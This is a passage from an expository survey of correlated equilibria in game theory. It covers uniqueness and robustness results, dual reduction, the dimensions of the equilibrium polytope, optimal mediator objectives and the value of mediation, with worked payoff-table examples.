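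Another class consists of games in which players choose numbers, such as prices or quantities, and have suitably concave payoffs. Rudov and colleagues credit the result to Abraham Neyman (1997) for potential games, and to Takashi Ui (2008) and to Cao, Tan and Zhou (2025) for more general ones. In a potential game, a single function $P$ tracks everyone's incentives: when one player changes their number, $P$ changes by as much as that player's payoff. Suppose $P$ is smooth and strictly concave, with its maximum at $x^*$. Now let every player who hears a recommendation $x_i$ move a small fraction of the way from $x_i$ to $x_i^*$. Player $i$'s payoff changes at the rate $(x_i^*-x_i)\,\partial P/\partial x_i$. A concave function never rises above its tangent planes, so these rates satisfy

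$$\sum_i (x_i^*-x_i)\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i}(x)\ \ge\ P(x^*)-P(x).$$

The right-hand side is positive unless the mediator recommends $x^*$. In a correlated equilibrium no player gains on average from moving, so the average of the left-hand side cannot be positive. The mediator must therefore recommend $x^*$ with probability one.

For example, suppose two firms produce quantities $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 6 at no cost and sell at the price $12-x-y$. The function $12(x+y)-x^2-y^2-xy$ is a strictly concave potential, and its maximum is at $x=y=4$, where each firm earns 16. Each would earn 18 if both produced 3, but no mediator can get them to do so even occasionally.

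Rudov and colleagues summarize the condition too broadly, as each player's payoff being concave in their own action. If two players choose numbers $x$ and $y$ and both receive $-(x-y)^2$, each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own number, but every pair of equal numbers is a Nash equilibrium. The potential, also $-(x-y)^2$, is not strictly concave because it is flat along the line $x=y$.

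The only correlated equilibrium of a game may also be inefficient. Seven (2026), in *Correlated optimin*, gives this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |

The only correlated equilibrium puts 1/3 on each Top cell and 1/6 on each Bottom cell, with expected payoffs of 1/2 and 2/3. If the mediator instead put 9/30 on (Top, Right) and 7/30 on each of the other cells, obedient players would both do better, with expected payoffs of 8/15 and 7/10. Players would follow three of the four recommendations, but a column player told to play Left would consider Top and Bottom equally likely and switch to Right.

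### Small errors in the payoffs

Payoffs are usually estimates, so it matters whether uniqueness depends on their exact values. Viossat (2008), in *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?*, proved that if a game has only one correlated equilibrium, so does every game with sufficiently similar payoffs, and the new equilibrium has the same support. The games with a unique correlated equilibrium therefore form an open set.

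The proof starts by showing that the unique equilibrium is quasi-strict, meaning that every action a player does not use is strictly worse for them than the actions they do use. This follows from dual reduction, described below. If the payoffs change slightly, the new game has a Nash equilibrium, which must be close to the old one because a limit of Nash equilibria is a Nash equilibrium and the original game has only one. Actions that had positive probability therefore still have positive probability, and actions that were strictly worse stay strictly worse. The old and new equilibria thus have the same support, and the same constraints are tight at both.

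It remains to rule out other correlated equilibria in the new game. Any others would also be close to the old equilibrium, so every constraint that was slack at the old equilibrium would be slack at them too. If the new polytope had more than one point, it would have a second extreme point, and some constraint would be tight at that point but slack at the new Nash equilibrium. That constraint was also slack at the old equilibrium, so it would have to be slack at the second extreme point, which is a contradiction.

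The uniqueness of a Nash equilibrium is less robust to small changes in payoffs. Viossat gives an example with three players, each choosing 0 or 1. Player 2 wants to differ from player 1, player 3 from player 2, and player 1 from player 3. A player who succeeds gets 1 and a player who fails gets 0, except that everyone gets 1 if all choose 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for all to choose 0. Now reduce player 3's payoff from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$ when player 3 chooses 1 and the others choose 0. Player 1 can then choose 1 with any probability up to $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ while the others stay at 0, so the game has infinitely many Nash equilibria however small $\varepsilon$ is.

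A mediator also has a choice in the original version of this game, although it has only one Nash equilibrium. The mediator can put probability 1/6 on each of the six profiles in which the players do not all choose the same number. A player told 0 then expects 2/3 from obeying and 1/3 from switching, and a player told 1 expects 2/3 either way. The players would therefore follow this plan, even though it is worse for all of them than everyone choosing 0.

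Rudov and colleagues use the extremality criterion from the previous section to show that in a unique correlated equilibrium, either nobody randomizes or exactly two players do. The only point in a set is an extreme point of that set, so if the equilibrium is regular, at most two players randomize. If it is not regular, a small change in payoffs gives a game whose equilibria are all regular. By Viossat's theorem, that game also has a unique correlated equilibrium with the same support, so the same bound applies. Exactly one player cannot randomize, because the others would strictly prefer their actions. They would still do so if that player's probabilities changed slightly, so there would be a second equilibrium.

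The result answers a question that He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz asked in 2025 by showing that no three-player game has a unique correlated equilibrium in which all three players randomize. It also gives a quick test for whether a game has more than one correlated equilibrium. It does if exactly one player or at least three players randomize in some Nash equilibrium.

### Zero-sum games: many distributions, one pair of payoffs

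In a two-player zero-sum game, the minimax theorem gives a number $v$, the value of the game, such that the row player can secure an average of at least $v$ and the column player can secure at least $-v$. Strategies that do this are called optimal. Seven proves that every correlated equilibrium gives the players exactly $v$ and $-v$. The row player could ignore the mediator and use an optimal strategy, so obeying must give the row player at least $v$. Likewise, obeying must give the column player at least $-v$. The payoffs sum to zero, so neither can be higher.

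The mediator may still have a lot of freedom over the distribution. For example, the number-picking game of Stein and colleagues can have millions of extreme correlated equilibria, all with payoffs of zero. That much freedom depends on coincidences in the payoffs. In a zero-sum game, given any recommendation to a player, the opponent's conditional probabilities form an optimal strategy. If each player has only one optimal strategy, a recommendation therefore gives a player no information about the opponent, and the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. Viossat cites a 1950 result by Bohnenblust and others that generic zero-sum games have only one Nash equilibrium, so they also have only one correlated equilibrium.

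If a game has the same incentives as a zero-sum game but is not itself zero-sum, payoffs may differ between correlated equilibria. Suppose the first player in the number-picking game also receives the absolute value of the second player's number. The first player cannot influence this bonus, so the set of correlated equilibria stays the same. If the available numbers are 1, ½, −½ and −1, the mediator can now give the first player any expected payoff from ½ to 1.

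The result also fails with more than two players. Any game becomes zero-sum if we add a player who makes no decisions and receives minus the sum of the others' payoffs. Adding such a player to Aumann's crossing game does not change the drivers' incentives or payoffs, so the mediator can still choose between (4,1) and (1,4).

### Dual reduction

Some games have incentive constraints that are tight in every correlated equilibrium. They lie between games with one correlated equilibrium and elementary games, where every incentive constraint can hold strictly. In 1997, Roger Myerson introduced dual reduction, which replaces such a game with a smaller one whose equilibria are all equilibria of the original.

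**Finding a dual vector.** A dual vector, used earlier as a certificate of impossibility, is a plan of switches whose summed gains are never negative. Write $\alpha_i(d_i\mid c_i)$ for the probability that player $i$ switches to $d_i$ after hearing $c_i$. The plan in which everyone always obeys is also a dual vector, but it reduces nothing. Viossat explains that some dual vector has $\alpha_i(d_i\mid c_i)>0$ for a given switch if and only if the incentive constraint for that switch is tight in every correlated equilibrium. If a dual vector uses the switch, the constraint must be tight, because no switch has a positive average gain in a correlated equilibrium and the plan's total gain cannot be negative, so every switch in the plan gains zero on average. The converse follows from linear duality. Elementary games therefore cannot be reduced.

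If a player applies the switching probabilities repeatedly, their actions form a Markov chain, a random process in which each move depends only on the current action. The chain eventually leaves some actions for good. The remaining actions fall into separate groups, and once the chain enters a group, it keeps visiting all the actions in that group and no others.

The reduced game drops the actions that the chain leaves for good and merges each group into a single action, which is to randomize over the group with probabilities that the chain does not change. An action that forms a group by itself stays as it was. Payoffs in the reduced game are expected payoffs in the original game.

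To see why equilibria carry over, suppose all the players except $i$ use strategies from the reduced game. The switches leave these strategies unchanged, so the total gain from the plan is player $i$'s gain alone. Let $\sigma_i$ be any strategy of player $i$ in the original game, and let $\alpha_i*\sigma_i$ be the strategy of drawing an action from $\sigma_i$ and then applying the switches once. Since the total gain is never negative,

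$$u_i(\alpha_i*\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})\ \ge\ u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}).$$

Applying the switches repeatedly therefore never hurts player $i$. The average over many rounds approaches a mixture of actions from the reduced game that is at least as good as $\sigma_i$. So if player $i$ had a profitable deviation in the original game, they would also have one in the reduced game, which is impossible at an equilibrium of the reduced game. The argument also covers correlated equilibria, because after any recommendation the others' play is a mixture of strategies that the switches leave unchanged.

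Under the dual vector from the previous section, both players in matching pennies ignore their recommendation and toss a fair coin. From either action, each player's chain moves to heads or tails with equal probability. Each player's two actions therefore form one group, and the chain's stationary distribution puts probability 1/2 on each. The reduced game has one action per player, and its only profile is the Nash equilibrium of the original game.

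If we double one player's payoffs, this plan stops being a dual vector, because that player's loss of 2 can outweigh the other's gain of 1. We can fix this by having the player with doubled payoffs toss the coin only half the time and obey otherwise. This halves that player's gains and losses without changing the long-run probabilities, so the reduced game has the same strategies. Viossat proves that rescaling payoffs never changes how a game can be reduced.

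The switches need not be symmetric. Myerson gives this example in *Dual Reduction of Bayesian Games*:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 |
| **Bottom** | 4, 3 | 6, 1 |

The row player always switches from Top to Bottom and switches back with probability 0.4. The column player switches from Left to Right with probability 0.6 and back with probability 0.8. At (Top, Left), the row player loses 3 by switching and the column player gains $0.6\times5=3$ on average, so their expected gains sum to zero, as they do in the other three cells. In the long run, the row player must move from Top to Bottom as often as from Bottom to Top, so Top has probability 2/7. The same calculation gives Left probability 4/7. The game's only Nash equilibrium has these probabilities.

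### What the smaller game leaves out

Dual reduction can discard correlated equilibria, including good ones. Myerson's notes include this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bottom is as good as Top against Left and better against Right. Similarly, Right is as good as Left against Top and better against Bottom. A player told Top therefore obeys only if certain that the other was told Left, and a player told Left obeys only if certain that the other was told Top. The correlated equilibria are the mixtures of (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right). The dual vector that moves Top to Bottom and Left to Right reduces the game to (Bottom, Right). A mediator who looked only at the reduced game would see payoffs of 1 each and miss (Top, Left), which gives each player 5.

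The discarded equilibrium is fragile because a player has reason to switch if there is any chance that the other will disobey. Something similar happens in Shapley's three-by-three game with diagonal payoffs of zero. Putting probability 1/6 on each off-diagonal cell is still a correlated equilibrium and gives each player 1/2, although each recommendation leaves the player indifferent to one of the alternatives. Myerson reduces the game to a single profile in which both players randomize evenly over all three actions and expect only 1/3 each. He suggests that the eliminated equilibrium may be "imperfect in some sense". Viossat shows that strict correlated equilibria, in which players strictly prefer to follow every recommendation they can receive, always survive the reduction.

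A game that reduces to a single profile can still have more than one correlated equilibrium. In any two-player zero-sum game, the plan in which both players ignore the mediator and use optimal strategies is a dual vector. The row player gets at least $v$ by switching alone, and the column player gets at least $-v$ by switching alone. These two payoffs sum to at least zero, which is the sum of the players' payoffs when both obey the mediator. Even the number-picking game can reduce to one profile in this way.

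The converse does hold if we repeat the reduction until the game is elementary. An elementary game with more than one profile has infinitely many correlated equilibria, and different equilibria of the reduced game correspond to different equilibria of the original. So a game with a unique correlated equilibrium must reduce to a single profile. Viossat also uses this to prove, without the fixed-point theorem that Nash used, that a unique correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

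Dual reduction also supplies the missing step in the robustness proof. With a strong dual vector, the summed gain is strictly positive at every impossible profile. The reduced game has a Nash equilibrium, which must be the unique equilibrium of the original game, so the switches leave that equilibrium unchanged. If one player tries an action that the equilibrium does not use, every resulting profile is impossible, and the summed gain is strictly positive. Because the switches do not change the other players' strategies, the whole gain goes to that player, who would do strictly better by switching away from the unused action.

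### How many dimensions the mediator can use

The dimension of the polytope is the number of independent ways in which a mediator can adjust the probabilities. It is at most the number of action profiles minus one, and the polytope is called full-dimensional when it reaches this limit. Viossat showed that this happens exactly when some correlated equilibrium satisfies every incentive constraint strictly, ignoring constraints between two actions that always give the player the same payoff. If one of the remaining constraints holds with equality at every correlated equilibrium, the polytope lies in a hyperplane and is not full-dimensional. Otherwise, averaging equilibria that satisfy different constraints strictly gives one that satisfies them all strictly. Every distribution close enough to that equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the polytope is full-dimensional.

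A linear program can check this condition by finding the largest $\delta$ such that some distribution satisfies all the relevant constraints by a margin of at least $\delta$. The polytope is full-dimensional if $\delta$ is positive. In a zero-sum game, the polytope is full-dimensional only when neither player's own action ever affects their payoff.

In two-by-two games without payoff coincidences, the polytope of correlated equilibria has dimension 0 or 3. When one player has two actions and the other has three, Brandenburg and colleagues found that the polytope is a point, the three-dimensional double pyramid of a two-by-two game, or a five-dimensional shape with 11 vertices and 8 facets. They also drew 100,000 random games with two and four actions, which gave dimensions 0, 3, 5 and 7, and 100,000 with two and five actions, which gave dimensions 0, 3, 5, 7 and 9. They conjectured that when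 the polytope of such a game is not full-dimensional, it has the same shape as the full-dimensional polytope of a game with fewer actions.

Draisma and colleagues proved a more general version for any number of players and actions. In a generic game, deleting every action that no correlated equilibrium uses leaves the set of correlated equilibria unchanged, which dual reduction does not guarantee. The remaining game's polytope is either full-dimensional or a single point. Deletion cannot add equilibria in a generic game, but it can when payoffs are tied, as in Viossat's example, where removing Bottom left the players willing to accept any recommendation.

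The proof uses the fact that small payoff changes do not alter the shape of a generic game's polytope. It starts with a correlated equilibrium that uses every action but is not a Nash equilibrium, so some player's beliefs about the others' actions depend on the recommendation. Small payoff changes can make each action slightly more attractive under the beliefs that go with it, leaving players indifferent only between actions whose recommendations lead to the same beliefs. The mediator can then change its probabilities slightly to make those beliefs differ too, and further payoff changes remove the remaining indifference. All the constraints then hold strictly, so the polytope is full-dimensional.

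For the three-by-three game with 79 vertices, Draisma and colleagues start from a plan that leaves four cells empty and gives the row player the same beliefs about the column player's action whether told to play Top or Centre. After they add a little probability to the empty cells and change payoffs by at most 0.15, all twelve incentive constraints hold strictly.

The theorem limits the possible dimensions in generic games:

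| Players' actions | Possible dimensions |
|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0, 3 |
| 2 × 3 | 0, 3, 5 |
| 3 × 3 | 0, 3, 5, 8 |
| 2 × 2 × 2 | 0, 3, 7 |

For example, the dimension 3 in the last row occurs when one player has a dominated action and the other two play a game like Aumann's.

The theorem also makes the maximal support easier to find. In a generic game, the maximal support consists of every combination of the actions that can occur. If the polytope of the remaining game is full-dimensional, some correlated equilibrium gives all of these combinations positive probability. If the polytope is a single point, that point is a Nash equilibrium, and because the players randomise independently, every combination of their actions has positive probability. It is therefore enough to test each action rather than each profile. With ten players and two actions each, this takes 20 tests instead of 1,024. When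 payoffs are tied, the mediator still has to test each profile.

Matching pennies shows why the single-point case is needed. All four actions can occur, so none can be deleted, and the maximal support contains all four profiles, but the polytope is a single point. Draisma and colleagues also state a shorter version of the theorem, in which a polytope that is not full-dimensional has the same shape as the full-dimensional polytope of a smaller game. For matching pennies, the smaller game can be any single cell, whose polytope is also a point. The two points are different distributions, because always recommending that cell in matching pennies would give the losing player a reason to switch.

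## Choosing the best correlated equilibrium for a given aim

A mediator that has many correlated equilibria to choose from needs a way to rank them. Suppose it puts a value $w(a)$ on every action profile. The best distribution then solves

$$\text{maximize }\ \sum_a w(a)\,\mu(a)\quad\text{subject to every incentive constraint},\quad \mu\ge 0,\quad \sum_a\mu(a)=1.$$

A mediator can find the best correlated equilibrium with the same program that tests whether a profile can occur, replacing the single probability with a general aim. Because the aim is linear in the probabilities, at least one of the best distributions is an extreme point. If the mediator has a list of the extreme points, it can evaluate the aim at each one. Otherwise, it can use a solver.

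### Total payoff and the worst-off player

When the aim is total payoff, $w(a)$ is the sum of the players' payoffs at $a$. In Aumann's game this sum is 0 for a collision, 5 when one driver goes and 6 when both give way. The table compares the five extreme points on this aim and three others.

| Extreme point | Total payoff | Lower of the two expected payoffs | Average of the lower payoff in each outcome | Probability of a collision |
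|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row player drives on | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Column player drives on | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent coin tosses | 4 | 2 | 5/4 | 1/4 |
| No collision | 16/3 | 8/3 | 5/3 | 0 |
| Never both yielding | 10/3 | 5/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The ceiling of 1/3 on (3,3) implies that the no-collision point has the highest total payoff. Total payoff is a natural aim when payoffs are amounts of money or time that the players could share. But maximizing it requires the mediator to compare one player's payoffs with another's, and the incentive constraints involve no such comparison. If the row player's payoffs count for more than 1.25 times the column player's, the mediator does best in Aumann's game by always letting the row player go instead. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, point out that maximizing the sum is still useful when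 such comparisons are meaningless, because no other correlated equilibrium can make one player better off without hurting another.

A mediator that cares about fairness may prefer to maximize the expected payoff of the worst-off player. This is also a linear program. We add a variable $t$, require every player's expected payoff to be at least $t$, and maximize $t$. However, the lowest expected payoff is not a linear function of the probabilities, so the best distribution need not be an extreme point. In the traffic-light game of Brandenburg and colleagues, no extreme point gives the worse-off driver more than 1/101, but a coin toss between the two pure equilibria gives each driver 1/2. With $n$ players, some mixture of at most $n$ extreme points is always optimal, because the best payoffs lie on the boundary of the set of reachable payoffs.

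That coin toss is fair before it lands, but afterwards one driver gets 1 and the other gets 0. If the mediator wants to protect whoever does worse in the actual outcome, it should set $w(a)$ to the lowest payoff any player gets at $a$, which makes the aim linear again. The fourth column of the table shows this aim for Aumann's game.

When only one event matters, such as a collision, the mediator can minimize its probability without quantifying anything else it values. This aim is the easiest to defend when payoffs are rough estimates, although the incentive constraints still depend on those estimates.

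### Paying for a safety margin

The best distribution for any of these aims usually leaves some players indifferent between obeying and switching, so a small error in the payoffs could make them disobey. The mediator can require every player to lose at least $\delta$ on average by disobeying, whatever they hear:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\mu(a_i,a_{-i})\bigl[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\bigr]\ \ge\ \delta\sum_{a_{-i}}\mu(a_i,a_{-i}).$$

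For a fixed $\delta$ this is still linear. In Aumann's game, the highest total payoff is then $5+(1-\delta)/(3+\delta)$:

| Margin $\delta$ | Probability of (3,3) | Highest total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 5.33 |
| 0.1 | 29.0% | 5.29 |
| 0.25 | 23.1% | 5.23 |
| 0.5 | 14.3% | 5.14 |
| 1 | 0% | 5.00 |

A margin of 0.1 lowers the drivers' total payoff by less than 1%. The largest possible margin is 1, and at that margin the mediator can only randomize between the two pure equilibria.

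### Ties

Several distributions may be equally good. Suppose a mediator in Aumann's game maximizes the sum of the cubes of the players' payoffs, an aim Rudov and colleagues use as an example. Both pure equilibria reach the maximum of 65, and so does every lottery between them. A mediator that wants only to avoid collisions can choose any mixture of the pure equilibria and the no-collision point, and the players' total payoff ranges from 5 to 16/3 across these mixtures.

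If several equilibria tie for the best value, a solver may return only one without reporting the others. To check for ties, we can constrain the aim to its best value, assign each profile a random number, and find the maximum and minimum expected value of that number. If the two values are equal, the solution is almost certainly unique. If they differ, the mediator can choose among the tied solutions by replacing the random numbers with a second aim, such as total payoff or a safety margin.

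### The set of reachable payoffs

Many aims depend only on the players' expected payoffs. With two players, the expected payoffs that correlated equilibria can achieve form a polygon, which is a linear image of the polytope of correlated equilibria.

Every corner of the polygon comes from at least one extreme point of the polytope, but not every extreme point gives a corner. Rudov and colleagues compare this to projecting a cube onto a plane. From most directions the projection is a hexagon, with six of the cube's corners at the hexagon's corners and the other two inside it.

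The coin-tossing equilibrium of Aumann's game is such a hidden corner. The mediator can give each driver the same expected payoff of 2 by using the never-both-yielding point with probability 2/3 and the no-collision point with probability 1/3. The four cells (0,0), (4,1), (1,4) and (3,3) then have probabilities 2/9, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/9 instead of 1/4 each. The drivers collide less often under this mixture, but projecting onto payoffs removes that difference. The coin-tossing equilibrium is therefore never the only best choice for a mediator that cares only about a weighted sum of payoffs.

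We can draw the polygon without listing the polytope's extreme points. Maximizing a weighted sum of the two payoffs gives a point on the polygon's boundary, and changing the weights, which can be negative, moves this point around the boundary.

### Any payoff polygon is possible

No general rule limits the shape of this set. Lehrer and colleagues prove that every polytope is the set of correlated equilibrium payoffs of some game. For two players, they put the desired corners on the diagonal of a payoff table and make the last row and the last column tempting. To get the triangle with corners (1,1), (3,1) and (2,4), we can use this game:

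| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Centre** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 0 | 2, 4 |

Bottom is as good as Top against Left and better against everything else, so a row player told Top obeys only if certain that the column player was told Left. Likewise, a row player told Centre must be certain that the column player was told Middle. Right is always at least as good for the column player as Left or Middle, so the column player obeys Left only if certain of Top, and Middle only if certain of Centre. Only the three diagonal cells can therefore occur. Each is a Nash equilibrium, so the mediator can implement exactly the lotteries over these three cells.

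Knowing the Nash payoffs does not help much either. As an earlier section reported, the correlated equilibrium payoffs of a two-player game can form any polygon that contains the Nash payoffs. Lehrer and colleagues prove this by attaching a block to an existing game. The block adds one new payoff pair for the mediator without adding a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the existing game has a single cell with payoffs of 1 each, and we want the mediator to be able to give both players 5:

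| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 6, 4 | 4, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **B** | 4, 6 | 0, 0 | 6, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **C** | 6, 4 | 4, 6 | 0, 0 | 0, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The mediator puts probability 1/6 on each of the six cells with payoffs of 6 and 4. If the row player is told to play A, they expect 5 from obeying, 5 from switching to D, 3 from B and 2 from C. The other recommendations work the same way.

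No other probabilities on these six cells would do. A row player told A can always get 5 from D when the column player is in the block, and so obeys only if the 6 is at least as likely as the 4, which means $p_{Ab}\ge p_{Ac}$. A column player told c has a similar alternative in d, which requires $p_{Ac}\ge p_{Bc}$. Continuing in this way gives

$$p_{Ab}\ge p_{Ac}\ge p_{Bc}\ge p_{Ba}\ge p_{Ca}\ge p_{Cb}\ge p_{Ab},$$

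so all six are equal. Any probability on the zeros of the block's diagonal, or on a cell where only one player is in the block, would break this chain. Every correlated equilibrium is therefore a mixture of the six-cell plan and (D, d). Players who randomize independently cannot use all six cells and avoid the diagonal, so (D, d) is the only Nash equilibrium.

Any two-player game with positive payoffs can replace the bottom-right cell, and any other payoffs above 1 can replace the 5s. If some payoffs are too low, adding a constant to all of them fixes this. Repeating the step once for each corner of the desired polygon proves the theorem. With more than two players, Lehrer and colleagues require the polytope to contain all the correlated equilibrium payoffs of the original game, not just its Nash equilibrium payoffs. They leave open whether this stronger condition is necessary.

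These games rely on exact ties between payoffs. In the triangle game, a small change in the payoffs can eliminate all the equilibria but one. But if we slightly lower the payoffs from disobeying, the players strictly prefer to obey, and the equilibria survive small changes. Lehrer and colleagues use this to show that for any finite set of Nash payoffs and any polytope containing it, there is an open set of games whose Nash payoffs are as close as we like to the finite set and whose correlated equilibrium payoffs are as close as we like to the polytope. So the variety of payoff sets does not depend on exact ties.

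### How much a mediator can add

*On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2008) measures the benefit with two ratios. The mediation value is the highest total payoff in a correlated equilibrium divided by the highest total in a Nash equilibrium. The enforcement value is the highest total in any action profile divided by the highest total in a correlated equilibrium. It measures the total payoff lost because the mediator cannot force anyone to obey. In Aumann's game, with the payoffs used here, the mediation value is 16/15 and the enforcement value is 9/8.

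The ratios make sense only if payoffs are non-negative and a payoff of zero has a meaning. Adding 10 to every payoff in Aumann's game leaves the gain from mediation at 1/3 but lowers the mediation value from about 1.07 to 1.01.

In two-by-two games with non-negative payoffs, the mediation value is at most 4/3. The worst case has two pure equilibria and one mixed equilibrium, so only the two extreme points that are not Nash equilibria need checking. Each of these is the mixed equilibrium with one cell deleted and the other probabilities rescaled, by Peeters and Potters' shortcut. If the deleted cell had probability $q$, rescaling multiplies the other cells' contribution to the expected total payoff by $1/(1-q)$. When the mixed equilibrium has the highest total of the three Nash equilibria, Ashlagi and colleagues show that $q$ is at most 1/4 for the only deletion that can raise the total, so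 the mediation value is at most 4/3. They get the same bound by similar algebra when a pure equilibrium has the highest total.

No smaller bound holds. If both drivers get $x-1$ when both yield, and a driver who goes alone gets $x$ while the other gets 1, the ratio is $4x/(3x+3)$, which is 1.32 for $x=100$ and approaches 4/3 as $x$ grows.

One more action for one player removes the limit altogether. Here is a game from the family that Ashlagi and colleagues use to prove this, with particular numbers filled in:

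| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1000, 0.99 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 2.99 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

The best Nash total is 4. The players miss the jackpot of 1,000 because a column player who is sure of Top prefers Middle to Left by 0.01. But the column player strongly prefers Left to Middle if the row player chooses Bottom, so a 1% chance of Bottom is enough to make Left acceptable. The mediator can put 9% on (Top, Left), about 0.09% on (Bottom, Left) and 90.9% on (Bottom, Right). Both players obey, and the expected total is about 94. A larger jackpot and a smaller gain from Middle can make the ratio of the mediator's total to the best Nash total as large as we like.

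With three players, the highest total payoff in any Nash equilibrium can be zero when a mediator can achieve a positive total. Ashlagi and colleagues give an example in which each player has two actions and the mediator achieves an expected total of 4.25. They also prove that this cannot happen with two players, because if payoffs are non-negative and the best Nash total is zero, every payoff in the game is zero.

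The enforcement value has no upper limit, even in two-by-two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs from cooperation can be arbitrarily large, but the mediator cannot recommend cooperation.

More useful limits exist for congestion games in which each player picks one facility, such as a road or a server, and gets a payoff that depends only on how many others pick it:

| Players and facilities | Highest mediation value |
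|---|---|
| Two players, two facilities | 4/3 |
| Two players, any number of facilities | at most 2 |
| Two players, crowding never helps | 1 |
| Three or more players, crowding never helps | unlimited |
| Any number of players, two facilities, payoffs fall linearly with crowding | between 9/8 and 1.618 |

The 9/8 in the last row comes from an example with three players and two facilities. The first facility pays each user 24, 12 or 0, depending on whether it has one, two or three users, and the second always pays 8. The best Nash total is 32, with two players at the first facility. Ashlagi and colleagues let the mediator choose uniformly at random among the six profiles in which the players do not all use the same facility. A player sent to the second facility is then indifferent, because switching would give 12 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, which averages 8. The expected total rises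 to 36, which is 9/8 of the best Nash total.

A mediator can sometimes do as well as someone who could force players to comply. In another of their examples, six players choose between two identical facilities, which pay each user 1.5, 1, 4, 4.5, 4.5 or 3 as the number of users rises from one to six. The highest possible total is 24, which a five-to-one split achieves. The lone player would rather join the others, so no such split is a Nash equilibrium, and in the only pure equilibria everyone uses the same facility, for a total of 18. But if the mediator picks the lone player and that player's facility at random, each player thinks there is a 5/6 chance of being in the group of five. Obeying then gives 4 on average, compared with 4/3 for switching, so everyone obeys.

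### Many identical players

The last example is a symmetric game, meaning the players have the same actions and swapping their names leaves the game unchanged. If the aim also treats the players alike, the mediator can consider only symmetric distributions without getting a worse result, because it can assign the roles in any plan at random.

Rudov and colleagues show that a mediator can implement every extreme symmetric correlated equilibrium with a few urns. Each urn holds one ball for every player, and each ball is labeled with an action. The mediator picks an urn at random without revealing which, and the players draw balls without replacement and take the actions on their labels. In the six-player example, there are two urns. One has five balls labeled with the first facility and one labeled with the second, and the other urn has these numbers reversed.

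With $m$ actions, at most $m(m-1)+1$ urns are needed, however many players there are. Every symmetric distribution is a mixture of urns, and by symmetry we need to check only one player's $m(m-1)$ incentive constraints. The usual counting argument for extreme points then gives the bound.

The linear program also becomes small. With 1,000 players and two actions, it has 1,001 unknowns instead of $2^{1000}$. These are the probabilities that exactly 0, 1, …, 1,000 players take the first action. In large groups, we can simplify further by drawing each player's label independently with the urn's proportions, since removing a few balls from a large urn hardly changes the proportions of those left.

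### Getting people to take part

Rudov and colleagues apply this to a large group in which each person decides whether to act, for example by joining a protest or contributing to a shared project. Not acting pays 0. If a fraction $x$ of the group acts, each person who acts gets

$$f(x)=8x(1-x)-1.$$

Acting is worthwhile when between about 15% and 85% of the group take part. With fewer people the action fails, and with more its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

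Without a mediator, almost all the benefit disappears, because if acting had a payoff clearly above zero, those staying out would join until it no longer did. In any Nash equilibrium, each person's payoff is at most the steepest slope of $f$ divided by the number of people. That slope is 8 here, so with 1,000 people nobody gets more than 0.008.

Sending 60% of the group every time would give the highest possible payoff, about 0.55 per head, but the other 40% would see that they would gain by acting and would join in. To keep them out, the mediator has to make them fear that they would be acting alone.

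Let $x$ be the randomly chosen fraction that the mediator tells to act. The average payoff per head is $\mathbb{E}[x f(x)]$. A person who hears "stay out" considers each fraction likely in proportion to how many people hear the same message under it, so they obey if

$$\mathbb{E}[(1-x)f(x)]\le 0.$$

Players told to act obey if $\mathbb{E}[x f(x)]\ge 0$. The best plan satisfies this condition automatically, because the mediator can always get zero by telling everyone to stay out.

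The best plan tells nobody to act with probability $1-p$, and tells a fraction $x$ to act with probability $p$. Acting alone pays $f(0)=-1$, so those told to stay out are indifferent when $1-p=p(1-x)f(x)$. Solving for $p$, the average payoff is

$$\frac{x f(x)}{1+(1-x)f(x)}.$$

The payoff per head is highest, at about 0.41, when $x\approx0.65$, which gives $p\approx0.77$. Half of all messages say "stay out". A person who receives one thinks there is a 45% chance that nobody is acting, in which case they would lose 1 by joining, and a 55% chance that the action is under way, in which case they would gain 0.83. Joining would earn them zero on average, so they have no reason to do it.

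The mediator sends 65% rather than the ideal 60% because a larger crowd leaves fewer people out, and those people gain less by joining. The mediator can then call off the action less often. Sending 60% would lower $p$ to 0.73 and the average payoff to 0.40.

To solve such problems for other functions, Rudov and colleagues plot the point $(xf(x),(1-x)f(x))$ for every $x$ from 0 to 1 and take the convex hull of the curve. Each point of the hull is the pair of averages for some random choice of $x$. The best plan is the rightmost point on or below the horizontal axis, and it uses at most two values of $x$. For small groups, the entrant's own effect on the crowd matters. With ten people and the same $f$, the mediator alternates between sending nobody and sending seven, for an average of 0.37 per head. The best pure Nash equilibrium, in which eight people act, gives 0.22.

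### Games too large to write out

A game with 100 players and two actions each has about $10^{30}$ action profiles, so its payoff table and the linear program are too large to write down. Large games of practical interest usually have a shorter description. In a graphical game, for instance, each player's payoff depends only on their neighbours in a network. Whether the mediator can work from such a description depends on whether it needs the best correlated equilibrium or just any one.

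| Kind of game | Finding one correlated equilibrium | Finding the highest total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Written out as a payoff table | fast | fast |
| Symmetric, or payoffs depend only on how many others choose each action | fast | fast |
| Graphical, with a tree-like network | fast | fast |
| Other graphical games | fast | NP-hard |
| Congestion and scheduling games | fast | NP-hard |
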